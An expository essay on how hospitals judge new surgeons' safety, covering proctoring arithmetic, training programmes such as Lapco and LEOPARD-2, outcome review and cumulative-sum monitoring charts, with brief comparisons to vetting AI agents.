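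Suppose the records of similar surgeons suggest a serious injury rate of around 0.5%, and the hospital gives this evidence about as much weight as 200 of a new surgeon's own cases. In a standard Bayesian calculation (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199), the hospital is 95% sure before her first case that her rate is below 1.49%. After 20 cases without a serious injury, it is 95% sure that her rate is below 1.36%, so nearly all of its confidence came from what it knew before she started.

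This is probably the best defence of asking for only three proctored cases. Credentialing has already provided most of the evidence that the surgeon is competent, and proctoring checks for problems that evidence didn't predict. The defence is weaker when the earlier evidence is thin, as it is for a surgeon whose only robotic experience is a weekend course. It's weaker still for a new kind of AI agent, because there are no similar practitioners with long records to compare it to.

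The earlier evidence matters so much because a hospital can't reliably separate good surgeons from mediocre ones by watching a few cases. In the Belgian gallbladder survey, the rate of bile duct injury was 1.3% for less experienced surgeons and 0.35% for more experienced ones. A surgeon with the higher rate has a 77% chance of completing 20 cases without such an injury, and a surgeon with the lower rate has a 93% chance. Most surgeons of either kind would pass, so the hospital learns very little from a pass about which kind it has.

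Bringing the upper limit below 1.3% takes a longer test, about 230 clean cases. If the hospital required a perfect run of that length, a surgeon with the better rate would fail more than half the time through bad luck alone.

A small number of supervised cases is much more likely to expose a surgeon who should not be operating at all. A surgeon who seriously harmed half her patients would have a one in eight chance of completing three cases without serious harm, and about a one in a thousand chance of completing ten. If she harmed one patient in ten, she would still pass three cases 73% of the time and ten cases 35% of the time. Three cases are therefore a rather weak test even for gross incompetence. Ten are a much better test, and going to twenty still helps, but a hospital could not realistically proctor enough cases to reveal a harm that happens once in a thousand operations.

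This arithmetic assumes that the supervised cases resemble the later ones, and they often don't. Gibbs and Auerbach report a recommendation that surgeons first try a laparoscopic operation only on carefully selected patients, with an experienced surgeon supervising. This is good for the patients, but the clean record then comes from easier cases done with help at hand. Cases may also not be independent, which is a particular worry with an AI agent because it can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients.

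A proctor may have concerns after a single case, even if the patient did well, because she can see the surgeon handle tissue roughly, lose track of an instrument outside the camera's view or hesitate over the anatomy. The GEARS scoring system, which Harley and colleagues describe in their 2023 review, turns such observations into ratings in six areas, including depth perception and force control. A hospital can learn more about technique from three cases that a proctor has watched and scored closely than from thirty for which it knows only that nobody was injured. To learn about rare injuries, the hospital has to combine results from many surgeons and keep collecting them long after the proctoring ends.

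## Do supervised training programmes protect patients?

Patients usually do well when an established surgeon learns a new operation under supervision, but it's much harder to show that the supervision makes her safer once she works alone. A good test would take surgeons about to start a new operation, randomly assign half to start under supervision and half to start after a course, and compare how their later patients did. No such trial appears to exist. The evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, registries, and trials that set out to answer other questions.

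A supervised programme can get good results for several reasons. It may admit surgeons who would have done well anyway, or it may teach its surgeons something useful. Its patients may be easier to operate on than those the surgeons treat later. The supervisor may also prevent harm by taking over when a case goes wrong, but this helps later patients only if the surgeon learns from it. A hospital that copies only the supervision may not get the same results if the programme did well for other reasons.

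### England's programme for bowel surgeons

In 2006 England's advisory body on treatments recommended offering laparoscopic surgery to all suitable patients with bowel cancer, but only a minority of British surgeons could do it. The Department of Health set up a national training programme, Lapco, which ran until 2013 at 11 centres. *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery Outcomes Improved After National Training Program (LAPCO) for Specialists* (Hanna, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2020) reports that 144 consultants who already specialised in bowel surgery did 1,782 operations under one-to-one supervision, or about 12 each.

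For each case, the trainer and the surgeon separately scored how much help she had needed with each of thirteen steps. When both thought she was ready, she sent in recordings of two operations she had performed independently. Two trainers then marked the recordings without knowing who she was. Lapco encouraged surgeons to take this test but did not require it, because their own hospitals decided what they were allowed to do afterwards.

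Only 0.5% of the supervised patients died within 30 days, and the researchers found no learning curve for deaths or complications. The share of operations that surgeons had to convert to open surgery was the one outcome that clearly improved with practice, falling from 5.9% to 3.0% after 12 cases. By contrast, Mackenzie's *Supervised training in laparoscopic colorectal surgery* found a national learning curve for deaths as English surgeons took up the technique. This is fairly good evidence that supervision protects patients while it lasts, although trainers may also have picked suitable patients for teaching.

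Hanna and colleagues tested whether later patients benefited. For the 108 surgeons who had done at least five supervised cases, they compared patients' outcomes in the three years before training with those in the three years after. They then subtracted the change over the same period among similar patients of surgeons outside the programme.

| Operations | 30-day deaths, Lapco surgeons (before, after) | 30-day deaths, other surgeons (before, after) | Difference between the changes, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
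|---|---|---|---|
| Laparoscopic | 2.6%, 0.8% | 2.1%, 1.9% | −1.6 (−3.4 to −0.2) |
| Open | 3.0%, 2.1% | 3.0%, 2.1% | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| All, including converted | 2.9%, 1.5% | 2.9%, 2.1% | −0.6 (−1.5 to 0.2) |

The row for all operations is the fairest test, because training changed which patients had laparoscopic surgery. Lapco surgeons increased the share of their cancer operations done laparoscopically from 13% to 51%, while the other surgeons went from 16% to 33%. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age, other illnesses and type of operation, but the national database did not record body weight, previous surgery or tumour details. Across all operations, deaths fell further among the trained surgeons' patients, but the difference could easily be chance. Even the laparoscopic result depends on only 13 deaths before training and 16 after it.

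Lapco clearly spread the technique, with no sign of extra deaths. This matters because the usual way of spreading a new operation had caused deaths. Hanna and colleagues also conclude that Lapco reduced mortality, but these figures are not enough to show that.

Selection could explain some of the improvement. Surgeons had to apply, and the analysis left out the 36 who did fewer than five training cases. Some ran out of time or changed jobs, but others may have been struggling. The researchers found no difference between the two groups' trends before training, which is reassuring about how good the volunteers were at the start but doesn't show that they would have improved at the same rate without Lapco.

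### What assessors can see in a video

Lapco's video test is the best-studied sign-off method in any of these programmes. *Clinical validity of consultant technical skills assessment* (Mackenzie, Ni and colleagues, 2015) analysed 171 videos from 85 consultants. Assessors marked 44 of the videos below the pass mark. Patients had complications after 25% of the operations in this low-scoring group and 8.7% of the rest. Surgeons in the low-scoring group also removed fewer lymph nodes, which doctors examine to see whether the cancer has spread.

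Those percentages match 11 of 44 operations and 11 of 127, so they seem to describe the filmed operations themselves. If so, assessors can recognise an operation that is likely to end badly from the recording alone. But the score may not predict how the surgeon's later patients will do, because a patient with difficult anatomy could both lower the surgeon's score and raise the risk of a complication.

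Hanna and colleagues did look at later practice and reported that the scores predicted "clinical performance", which they measured by how often a surgeon went on to operate laparoscopically. Surgeons who scored above 3.12 out of 4 used the technique in 66% of later cases, compared with 44% for the others. Surgeons may use it more because they are skilled or because they are confident.

The case counts in the 2015 study are more useful for judging supervision. High and low scorers had done about the same number of laparoscopic bowel operations, with medians of 37 and 40, but the high scorers had done 18 of theirs in structured training and the low scorers only nine. This suggests that supervised cases teach more than unsupervised ones, though the surgeons who made time for more training may also have been keener learners. Mackenzie's thesis puts competence at around 30 supervised cases. *Supporting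 laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* reports that surgeons who taught themselves needed 150 to 200. The average Lapco surgeon had 12 supervised cases, so many of them probably finished learning on their own.

A newer European programme in robotic bowel surgery has a stricter test. *ColoRobotica* describes a final assessment in which two trainers blindly mark two complete, unedited recordings, one of which must show a low rectal operation. Surgeons therefore can't cut out a bad stretch or submit two easy cases, though they can still choose recordings of their best operations.

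### Trained surgeons and the LEOPARD-2 trial

Pancreatoduodenectomy is one of the hardest operations in abdominal surgery. The surgeon removes the head of the pancreas, the duodenum and part of the bile duct, then joins the remaining pancreas, bile duct and stomach to the small bowel. If the join to the pancreas leaks, the patient can die. Operating through small incisions might help patients recover faster, but it makes the joins harder to sew.

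Dutch surgeons introduced laparoscopic pancreatoduodenectomy very carefully. They first trained every pancreatic centre in the country in an easier operation, removing the tail end of the pancreas laparoscopically. A second programme, LAELAPS-2, then taught pancreatoduodenectomy with a detailed description of the technique, videos, and proctoring by Dutch and foreign experts. *Minimally invasive versus open pancreatoduodenectomy (LEOPARD-2)* (de Rooij, van Hilst and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first four centres to pass 20 cases did 114 operations in the programme, and that 4% of the patients died of complications within 90 days.

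The surgeons then tested the operation in a randomised trial, LEOPARD-2. Participating surgeons needed at least five years' experience of the open operation, both stages of laparoscopic training, and at least 20 minimally invasive pancreatoduodenectomies. De Rooij and colleagues considered 20 cases enough to pass the learning curve for safety, citing a worldwide survey of surgeons.

Among the first 40 patients who had surgery, three of the 20 in the laparoscopic group died within 90 days, and none of the 20 in the open group did. The safety board allowed the trial to continue, then stopped it after 99 operations. By then five of 50 laparoscopic patients had died of complications, compared with one of 49 in the open group. The laparoscopic patients hadn't recovered any faster.

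The difference in deaths could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.59 to 40. But if the surgeons' true death rate had stayed at its earlier 4%, five or more deaths in 50 operations would happen only about one time in twenty.

LEOPARD-2 randomised patients between two operations. Because it didn't randomise surgeons to training or no training, it can't show that the training failed, and untrained surgeons might have done far worse. But the trial does show that a respected programme, a threshold of 20 cases and an acceptable early record were together not enough to make anyone confident that the new operation was as safe as the old one.

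Perri, van Hilst and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching modern pancreatic surgery*, point to the number of cases as a possible explanation for LEOPARD-2's result. The trial's centres did a median of 19 laparoscopic pancreatoduodenectomies a year, and an American registry study had found more complications at centres doing fewer than 22 minimally invasive ones. Published learning curves for the laparoscopic operation range from five cases to 55, and most measure operating time. A Chinese trial with 656 patients at highly experienced centres found similar death rates for laparoscopic and open surgery. The meta-analysis *Minimally Invasive Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy* pooled the randomised trials and found no difference in deaths among 1,794 patients, though its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. LEOPARD-2's result may therefore have been due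 to chance, or its surgeons may have needed more practice, but the trial was too small to show which.

Dutch centres later moved to the robot, again with a national training programme. *Nationwide outcomes of 1000 robotic pancreatoduodenectomies* (Emmen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 1,000 operations at 13 centres. Conversions to open surgery fell from 21.7% in a centre's first 15 cases to 7.5% after its 84th. The death rate did not fall; it was 1.9% in the first 15 cases and 3.9% after the 84th, a difference well within chance. The programme had advised surgeons to avoid patients with the riskiest anatomy, and surgeons relaxed this restriction as they gained experience. The harder cases may have offset their improving skill.

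The newest programme, LEARNBOT, trained 40 surgeons at 20 European centres. *Pan-European Training Program for Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy (LEARNBOT)* (Jones, Zwart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surgeons first trained at length on simulators and artificial organs. Before a surgeon could operate on a patient, an expert had to approve a "graduation video" of her sewing the joins on artificial tissue. All 40 eventually passed. A proctor then attended each centre's first operation.

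In the 486 operations that followed, 2.7% of patients died in hospital or within 30 days, and the rate did not differ significantly between a centre's first 15 cases and its later ones. These results are encouraging for such a dangerous operation, but there was no comparison group of untrained surgeons. A single proctored case also can't have taught anyone much, so if LEARNBOT protects patients, most of the protection probably comes from the preparation and the choice of experienced centres.

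### Recurrences after the proctor has left

In rectal cancer surgery, some of the most serious failures take a year or more to appear. The surgeon removes the rectum and the fatty tissue around it, and if she leaves cancer cells behind or spills them, the tumour can grow back in the pelvis. Around 2010, surgeons began doing the deepest part of this operation through the anus, which gives a better view in a narrow pelvis.

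The Netherlands set up a training pathway for the transanal technique in 2014. To enter it, a surgeon needed at least 50 laparoscopic operations of the same type and experience of working through a single port in the anus, and her hospital had to expect at least 20 transanal cases a year (Veltcamp Helbach, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2019, *Structured training pathway and proctoring*). She took a two-day course that included practice on cadavers. A proctor who had done more than 50 transanal cases then attended her first operations until both agreed that she could operate alone, usually after about five.

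The early results looked good on the measures immediately available to surgeons. In the first ten cases at each of 12 hospitals, every specimen was complete or nearly complete, and only 5% had cancer cells at or close to the outer edge. Nearly a fifth of patients had a major complication, but Veltcamp Helbach and colleagues concluded that the pathway had introduced the procedure safely, judging by the operation itself and the pathology.

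A year later, van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2020) reported in *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* that the cancer had come back in the pelvis in 12 of the same 120 patients. In eight of those 12, it was growing in several places at once. When the researchers matched 109 of the patients to people who had had laparoscopic surgery in an earlier trial, the recurrence rate was 8.3% among the 109, compared with 1.8% in the laparoscopic group.

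The proctors could not have known about the recurrences, because a typical recurrence appeared 16 months after the operation and a typical hospital did its first ten cases in about 12 months. Surgeons had been working alone for months by the time their hospital's first patient was likely to have a visible recurrence.

This cohort also allows a rare direct comparison of proctored and unproctored cases. The cancer returned in four of 60 patients from the hospitals' first five operations, when a proctor usually attended, and in eight of 60 from the next five. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the later patients were in worse health. Still, surgeons should have been better by the second five, so proctors may have been preventing mistakes. A study would need roughly 310 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

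Norway stopped using the technique. Its national audit, which van Oostendorp and colleagues discuss, found 12 recurrences among 157 patients and estimated that the rate would reach 11.6% after 2.4 years. The Norwegian researchers blamed the technique because several recurrences came late in each hospital's series, when surgeons should have finished learning. The Dutch researchers replied that the surgeons may all still have been learning, because four hospitals had done nearly all the operations, averaging fewer than ten a year per hospital.

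The Dutch data support the learning curve as an explanation. At four hospitals that kept using the technique, the cancer returned in 15% of the first ten patients, 4.2% of the next 30 and 3.8% after that. These raw percentages understate recurrence in the later patients, who had probably had less time for one to appear, and they exclude hospitals that gave up the technique. But *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, a larger external audit of 624 patients, adjusted for length of follow-up and how advanced the tumours were, and still found that recurrence depended on experience.

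Van Oostendorp and colleagues recommend proctoring more than ten cases, followed by an independent video assessment. This would probably help, since a proctor who stays for more cases can correct a loose stitch before cancer cells escape through it. But it would not have revealed the problem much sooner, because that required following the patients for two or three years.

### Choosing who may take part

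Trials of carotid stenting show what happens when organisers put more of their effort into choosing operators. A narrowed carotid artery in the neck can cause a stroke. A surgeon can cut the artery open and clear it, or an operator can thread in a stent, a mesh tube that holds it open. Cardiologists, radiologists and surgeons all took up stenting with very different amounts of practice, so each trial's organisers had to decide who was good enough.

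The French EVA-3S trial required little stenting experience. Operators qualified with 12 carotid stentings, or with 35 stentings in the large arteries leaving the heart if at least five were carotid. Those with less experience could take part under a tutor. The trial stopped early. In its 2006 results, 9.6% of patients had a stroke or died within 30 days of stenting, compared with 3.9% after surgery.

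CREST, a larger North American trial, was stricter. A committee reviewed each operator's experience and past results, and most applicants also had to submit up to 20 further cases before they could treat trial patients. Among patients with previous symptoms, like all those in EVA-3S, 6.0% had a stroke or died within 30 days of stenting, compared with 3.2% after surgery. *Carotid Artery Stenting* reports that over four years the two treatments had similar combined rates of stroke, heart attack and death (7.2% with stenting and 6.8% with surgery).

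Many doctors concluded that better vetting had made stenting safer. They may be right, but the trials also differed in other ways. For example, EVA-3S at first let operators work without a filter to catch loose debris. Within EVA-3S, results also did not clearly differ between the patients of experienced operators and those of operators who were working under a tutor or had recently stopped. If inexperience were the whole explanation, the experienced operators should have done noticeably better.

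Strict vetting didn't produce equal results among CREST's operators, either. *Asymptomatic Carotid Stenosis* reports that vascular surgeons and interventional radiologists had worse stenting results in the trial than cardiologists and neuroradiologists, perhaps because they had less practice with catheters or received harder cases. The same review notes that ACAS, an earlier trial of carotid surgery, rejected 40% of surgeon applicants because of their safety records, and that the trial's results may not apply to ordinary practice.

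That warning applies to newer evidence too. *Reconsidering Carotid Artery Stenting for Asymptomatic Carotid Stenosis* reports that in the CREST-2 trial, stenting lowered the four-year rate of stroke or death by 3.2 percentage points compared with medical treatment alone. *Carotid artery stenting with open vs closed stent cell configurations* notes that the trial's companion registry also uses a committee from several specialties to approve each operator. The small benefit seen in the trial could disappear if the stenting were done by someone the committee would have rejected.

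### Selection, teaching, easier cases or supervision?

All these programmes started with experienced specialists, and most of them combined several kinds of protection.

| Programme | Who could enter | Supervised or reviewed cases | Who signed off, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapco | Consultant bowel surgeons | About 12 on average | Two blinded assessors, from two videos (voluntary) |
| LAELAPS-2 and LEOPARD-2 | Pancreatic surgeons with five years of open experience | Proctored sessions | Trial organisers, on completion of training and 20 cases |
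| LEARNBOT | Surgeons with five years of pancreatic experience and ten robotic cases | First case at each centre | An expert, from a video of work on artificial tissue |
| Dutch transanal pathway | Surgeons with 50 laparoscopic rectal cases | About five | The proctor, in agreement with the surgeon |
| EVA-3S | Operators with 12 carotid stentings, or fewer with a tutor | Varied | The tutor |
| CREST | Operators whose record satisfied a committee | Up to 20 | The committee, from submitted results |

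Selection can't fully explain the results. The Dutch transanal surgeons were about as well qualified as anyone starting a new technique could be, and their early patients still had a high rate of recurrence. But selection does make it risky to apply the results to less experienced surgeons, because nobody knows how a surgeon with ten laparoscopic cases would have done on the same pathway.

Small experiments have tested teaching more directly. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study in which 16 trainees each removed two gallbladders under supervision. Eight of them also had an hour of coaching over a video of their first operation, and only that group improved significantly by the second. The researchers did not randomise the trainees, but both groups had a supervisor in the room, so the difference suggests that the coaching taught something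 that supervision alone didn't.

A randomised study of cardiologists learning carotid angiography, an X-ray examination of the same arteries, points to the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality in the Training of Vascular Surgeons* reports that those who trained on a simulator made 49% fewer errors than those who learned on patients with a mentor. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a randomised test of supervised practice. But it compared two ways of teaching and measured errors during a diagnostic procedure, so it provides little evidence about whether a surgeon should have a proctor after simulator training.

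The hardest explanation to rule out is that supervised surgeons had easier cases. The introduction to *Early experience with robotic pancreatoduodenectomy versus open pancreatoduodenectomy* notes that patient selection can bias early results in either direction. Surgeons may begin with the fittest patients, but also with small tumours in a soft pancreas, which is more likely to leak. *Short-term clinical outcomes of a European training programme for robotic colorectal surgery* compared 323 training operations with 626 by the programme's graduates and 181 by proctors, and found similar rates of complications, reoperations and deaths. However, the groups differed in how many patients had cancer and how many had rectal surgery, which is harder than surgery higher in the bowel.

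*Increased Rate of MIS and Improved Outcomes in Colorectal Surgery* (2026) reports complications in only 2.46% of mentored cases in a Romanian programme modelled on Lapco. Among the English videos, even the operations that passed had a rate of 8.7%. The Romanian rate looks too good to accept without an explanation. The surgeons may have started with easier patients or counted fewer minor complications.

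The evidence for supervision is strongest for patients treated under it. Lapco found no learning curve in their deaths. *Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections*, a matched comparison, found that patients did no worse in the short or long term when a specialist in training operated with a trainer assisting at the table. The evidence is much weaker for patients treated after a surgeon's supervised training ends. *Acquiring Advanced Laparoscopic Colectomy Skills* reports that surgeons who take a course and then seek no further training are three times as likely to have complications, but surgeons who seek more training may be more careful to begin with.

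On balance, a hospital has good reason to put an expert in the room for a surgeon's first cases of a difficult operation, but much less reason to treat the completed cases as evidence that the surgeon is now safe.

### Withdrawing supervision in steps

Most of these programmes ended supervision all at once. In residency, the years of hospital training after medical school, supervisors are supposed to withdraw it gradually, and medical educators have developed a scale for doing so. The scale applies to one *entrustable professional activity* at a time. Dehghani Poudeh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2021), in *Entrustability levels of general internal medicine residents*, define this as an activity that a health professional can perform without direct supervision in a defined environment. Repairing a groin hernia is one example. The usual scale has five levels:

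1. The trainee may only watch.
2. She may act with a supervisor in the room.
3. She may act alone while a supervisor stays close enough to come quickly.
4. She may act without supervision.
5. She may supervise others.

A trainee can be at level 4 for hernias and level 2 for bowel cancer, much as a surgeon can hold one privilege and lack another. Level 3 is useful because it adds an option between having a proctor present and having none. The supervisor is down the corridor, so the trainee makes her own decisions and can call for help, but this works only if she knows when to call.

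Supervisors disagree about how independently trainees can operate. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* reports that British trainees in their final year did 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs unsupervised, and that 89.7% of these trainees had reached level 4 in a formal assessment of the operation. At one American centre discussed in the study, about 40% of the teaching surgeons said trainees could not do this operation independently at any stage. Fewer than 20% of the trainees there reported nobody trusted them to do it alone. British training is longer, which may explain part of the gap. But hernia repair is among the most common operations in general surgery, so if the American teachers were right, some residents were graduating without a basic skill.

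A larger American study followed 536 surgical trainees in 2015 and 2016 and concluded that not all of them were ready to do core operations alone by the end of residency. Employers would therefore have had good reason to watch new graduates' first cases, even if the graduates were certified.

Ratings can also change faster than ability. In a pilot at American medical schools, committees judged whether 732 graduating students were ready for indirect supervision, roughly level 3, in a range of activities. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* reports that the share of judgements in which students were found ready rose from 43.4% in 2019 to 60.1% in 2020. Students are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. The schools had collected more assessments from the wards, which probably made committees more comfortable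 judging students ready. In both years, committees judged few students ready to write orders or obtain informed consent, and had few assessments of either.

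## Does outcome review catch surgeons who do badly?

Outcome review can catch a surgeon who does very badly at a common, risky operation, if someone checks the figures. It usually misses a surgeon whose patients die at twice the normal rate, because most surgeons do too few operations for the difference to show. Many hospitals also review so little that they could miss a much larger difference.

### What hospitals review

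In 2025, Joint Commission surveyors found failings in the medical staff requirements in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys, according to Vargas. The ten requirements they cited most often included the three on ongoing evaluation and two on focused evaluation. Some hospitals used the same measures for every specialty, such as length of stay, readmissions and whether doctors completed their records. A radiologist rarely decides how long a patient stays, so length of stay doesn't show whether she reads scans correctly. Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion or a checklist, with no objective data. Some had no data when they renewed a doctor's privileges, or reviewed doctors every two years when it should have been every six months. Some never finished the focused evaluation for a new privilege, or ran a general one that didn't cover that privilege.

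A hospital can also comply fully with the Joint Commission's requirements and learn very little about its surgeons. In an older Relias Media article, *Are you on board with The Joint Commission's FPPE/OPPE requirements?*, a Joint Commission official explains that surveyors judge a hospital against whatever process it has defined, and that a small set of data is acceptable. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes one hospital's programme, which checks whether every doctor has met annual education requirements, completed records on time and avoided complaints. A surgeon could do all this and still injure bile ducts. The hospital adds measures for each specialty, but their value depends on the clinical chief who chooses them.

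Few studies seem to have tested whether focused or ongoing evaluation identifies poor performers or improves patients' results. In the Credentialing Resource Center's *FPPE five years on*, the consultant Rick Sheff wrote that it was hard to show that focused evaluation added much value beyond meeting the standard. This is one consultant's experience, but he had no obvious reason to understate the value of a process that hospitals paid consultants to explain. A survey of about 120 physicians, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, found that only 4.2% saw benefits for patient care. Comments such as "Sham peer review ruined my career" suggest that doctors with grievances were especially likely to respond, and doctors' opinions can't show whether the reviews identified poor performers.

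### Too few operations

Even a diligent reviewer needs data from enough operations to tell whether a surgeon is performing poorly. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine calculated how many operations a surgeon would have to do for these rates to reliably show poor performance. They defined poor performance as a patient death rate twice the national rate, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*.

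A test's *power* is the chance that it will detect a surgeon who is performing poorly. A test with 60% power finds six out of ten such surgeons and misses the other four. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a typical surgeon did about ten bowel cancer operations a year and would have needed ten times as many for even 60% power. Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart or hip fracture operations to reach that power, but only 17% did enough bowel cancer operations and only 9% did enough operations to remove the oesophagus or stomach. Five years of data raised the last two figures to about a third, but a surgeon who was performing poorly would keep operating while the hospital waited for the data.

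*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) checked the figures that the health service had published. The last column below is the average death rate multiplied by the average number of cases.

| Operation | Death rate | Cases per surgeon | Deaths expected in an average surgeon's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 3.0% within 90 days | 55 | 1.7 |
| Oesophagus or stomach cancer | 4.5% within 90 days | 23 | 1.0 |
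| Planned repair of the abdominal aorta | 2.2% within 30 days | 32 | 0.7 |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% within 90 days | 48 | 0.2 |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% in hospital | 69 | 0.06 |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% in hospital | 75 | 0.05 |

A thyroid surgeon whose patients died at five times the normal rate would still usually have no deaths in her record. Harrison and colleagues doubt she would do enough operations in her whole career for anyone to have a good chance of detecting the problem. Across all six types of operation, official reviewers found only one surgeon's results unacceptable.

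For colon cancer, Harrison and colleagues estimated that 55 cases give only about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose death rate is three times the average. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it depends on the reviewer's threshold, and theirs requires about seven deaths in 55 cases. A hospital that looked into every surgeon with five or more deaths would catch about 56% of those with tripled mortality and wrongly suspect about 2.5% of average surgeons. With 742 colon surgeons in the data, that could mean around 18 unnecessary inquiries. That would be reasonable if an inquiry means reading some records, but not if it means suspending someone.

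Both groups of researchers recommend measuring more common outcomes and judging rare ones at the hospital level. This helps, but measuring more common outcomes doesn't completely solve the problem. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, describes an analysis of seven outcome measures for 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability was 0.1. Only about a tenth of the variation in a typical measure reflected real differences between physicians, so a ranking of surgeons by such a measure would mostly reflect chance.

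### Adjusting for the patients

Raw death rates are also unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients. Researchers try to correct for this with *risk adjustment*. They use past records to estimate each patient's chance of dying, given factors such as age, illness and type of operation. They add up these chances to get the expected number of deaths, then compare it with the actual number.

Suppose low-risk patients have a 2% chance of dying and high-risk patients a 12% chance. One surgeon operates on 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, so she should expect four deaths, but she has five. Another operates on 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk patients, so she should expect ten deaths, but she has eight. The second surgeon has a higher death rate (8% against 5%) but has done better than expected, while the first has done worse.

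Adjustment can correct only for recorded risks. If a surgeon turns away patients who look frail, and the database has no measure of frailty, her expected number of deaths will be too high and she will appear more skilful than she is. In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, a report on child heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, Spiegelhalter (1999) accepted that he could not separate unmeasured differences between patients from differences in the quality of care. More recently, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warned that precise figures can create an "illusion of objectivity" even after sophisticated adjustment.

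Review can lead surgeons to choose easier patients. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* found that 57% of surveyed physicians reported avoiding complex cases. The sample was probably unrepresentative, but a surgeon who expects the hospital to judge her next ten cases does have a good reason to refer the hardest one to a colleague. This improves her record, but the patient may have to travel further or go without the operation.

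### Updating the record after every case

Hospitals can use *sequential monitoring*, a method that factories used before surgeons did, instead of waiting for an annual review. They keep a cumulative chart, like those used for learning curves, and investigate as soon as the running score crosses a preset limit.

The best-known surgical example comes from de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*. Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon at Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London, analysed the 104 arterial switch operations he had performed on newborns whose two main arteries left the heart from the wrong sides. In this operation, the surgeon swaps the arteries and moves the tiny vessels that supply the heart itself. Only one of his first 52 patients died. Then patients 53, 55, 59, 63, 64, 67 and 68 died. After the 55th patient, and again after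 the 64th, he visited another hospital with a low death rate. He retrained at a third hospital after the 68th, and one of his next 36 patients died.

De Leval and colleagues then calculated when a chart would have revealed the problem. They set 2% as the acceptable death rate and 5% as the unacceptable one, with an "alert" limit at 80% confidence and an "alarm" limit at 95%. The chart would have crossed the alert limit at patient 59 and the alarm limit at patient 64.

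A second chart also included near misses, an idea taken from aviation. A near miss was a case in which the team had to put the child back on the heart-lung machine after trying to take her off it. With limits suited to these more common events, the alert would have come at patient 49, before the run of deaths began, and the alarm at patient 59. Four children died between that point and the surgeon's retraining.

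This is good evidence that near misses can give an earlier warning, but it comes from one surgeon, and the researchers chose the definition of a near miss after they knew about the deaths. How much the charts would have added is also unclear, since de Leval was worried enough to visit another hospital before the chart of deaths would have alerted him. After the visits he tended to stop using a drug called phenoxybenzamine, which may have made things worse, since the later analysis linked the drug to fewer deaths. The analysis could not explain about half of the extra risk during the bad run, so he suspected his own performance. The improvement after he retrained supports this, though some of it could be the end of a run of bad luck.

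### How the score works

The running score measures how much better one explanation fits the surgeon's results than another. Suppose a hospital considers a complication rate of 5% acceptable and 10% unacceptable. It is willing to reject an acceptable surgeon 5% of the time and accept an unacceptable one 5% of the time. The scores are natural logarithms:

- Each complication adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, because complications are twice as likely at the unacceptable rate.
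- Each clean case subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. Clean cases are only slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate.
- The limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944. At either limit, the results are 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other.

The hospital rejects the surgeon if her score reaches +2.944 and accepts her if it reaches −2.944. While the score is between those limits, the hospital keeps counting cases. Ten clean cases bring the score to −0.54, and a complication in the eleventh raises it to +0.15. It takes 13 clean cases to cancel out one complication.

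A surgeon with no complications needs 55 cases to reach acceptance, and one with a single complication needs 69. A surgeon is rejected after five complications in a row, five in the first 14 cases, or ten in the first 83.

Most surgeons will have mixed records, which take longer to judge. On average, the test needs about 160 cases to reach a decision on a surgeon whose true complication rate is 5%, and about 130 if it is 10%. A surgeon with the 10% rate, operating as often as the typical colon surgeon in Harrison and colleagues' data, would take seven years to reach 130 cases. About 13 of those patients would have complications, roughly twice as many as with an acceptable surgeon. This test is one of the most efficient available, and it counts complications, which are more common than deaths.

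The same arithmetic reproduces the dates in de Leval's first chart. With rates of 2% and 5%, each death adds 0.916 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.031. After one death in 52 patients, the score is about −0.67. It passes the alert limit of 1.386 at patient 59 and the alarm limit of 2.944 at patient 64.

De Leval's good early record therefore delayed the alarm, because the new deaths first had to cancel it out. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a chart that avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below zero. On that chart, de Leval would have reached the same alarm limit by patient 63 at the latest. But a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm about even an excellent surgeon, so the hospital has to choose limits that balance missed problems against unnecessary inquiries.

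The score can account for each patient's risk, as *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) did for heart surgery. Suppose the chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled. If a patient with a 2% risk of death dies, the score rises by 0.67, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.02. For a patient with a 30% risk, it rises by 0.43 or falls by 0.26. A surgeon therefore gets much more credit for saving a very sick patient and loses less if the patient dies, which reduces the incentive to turn such patients away.

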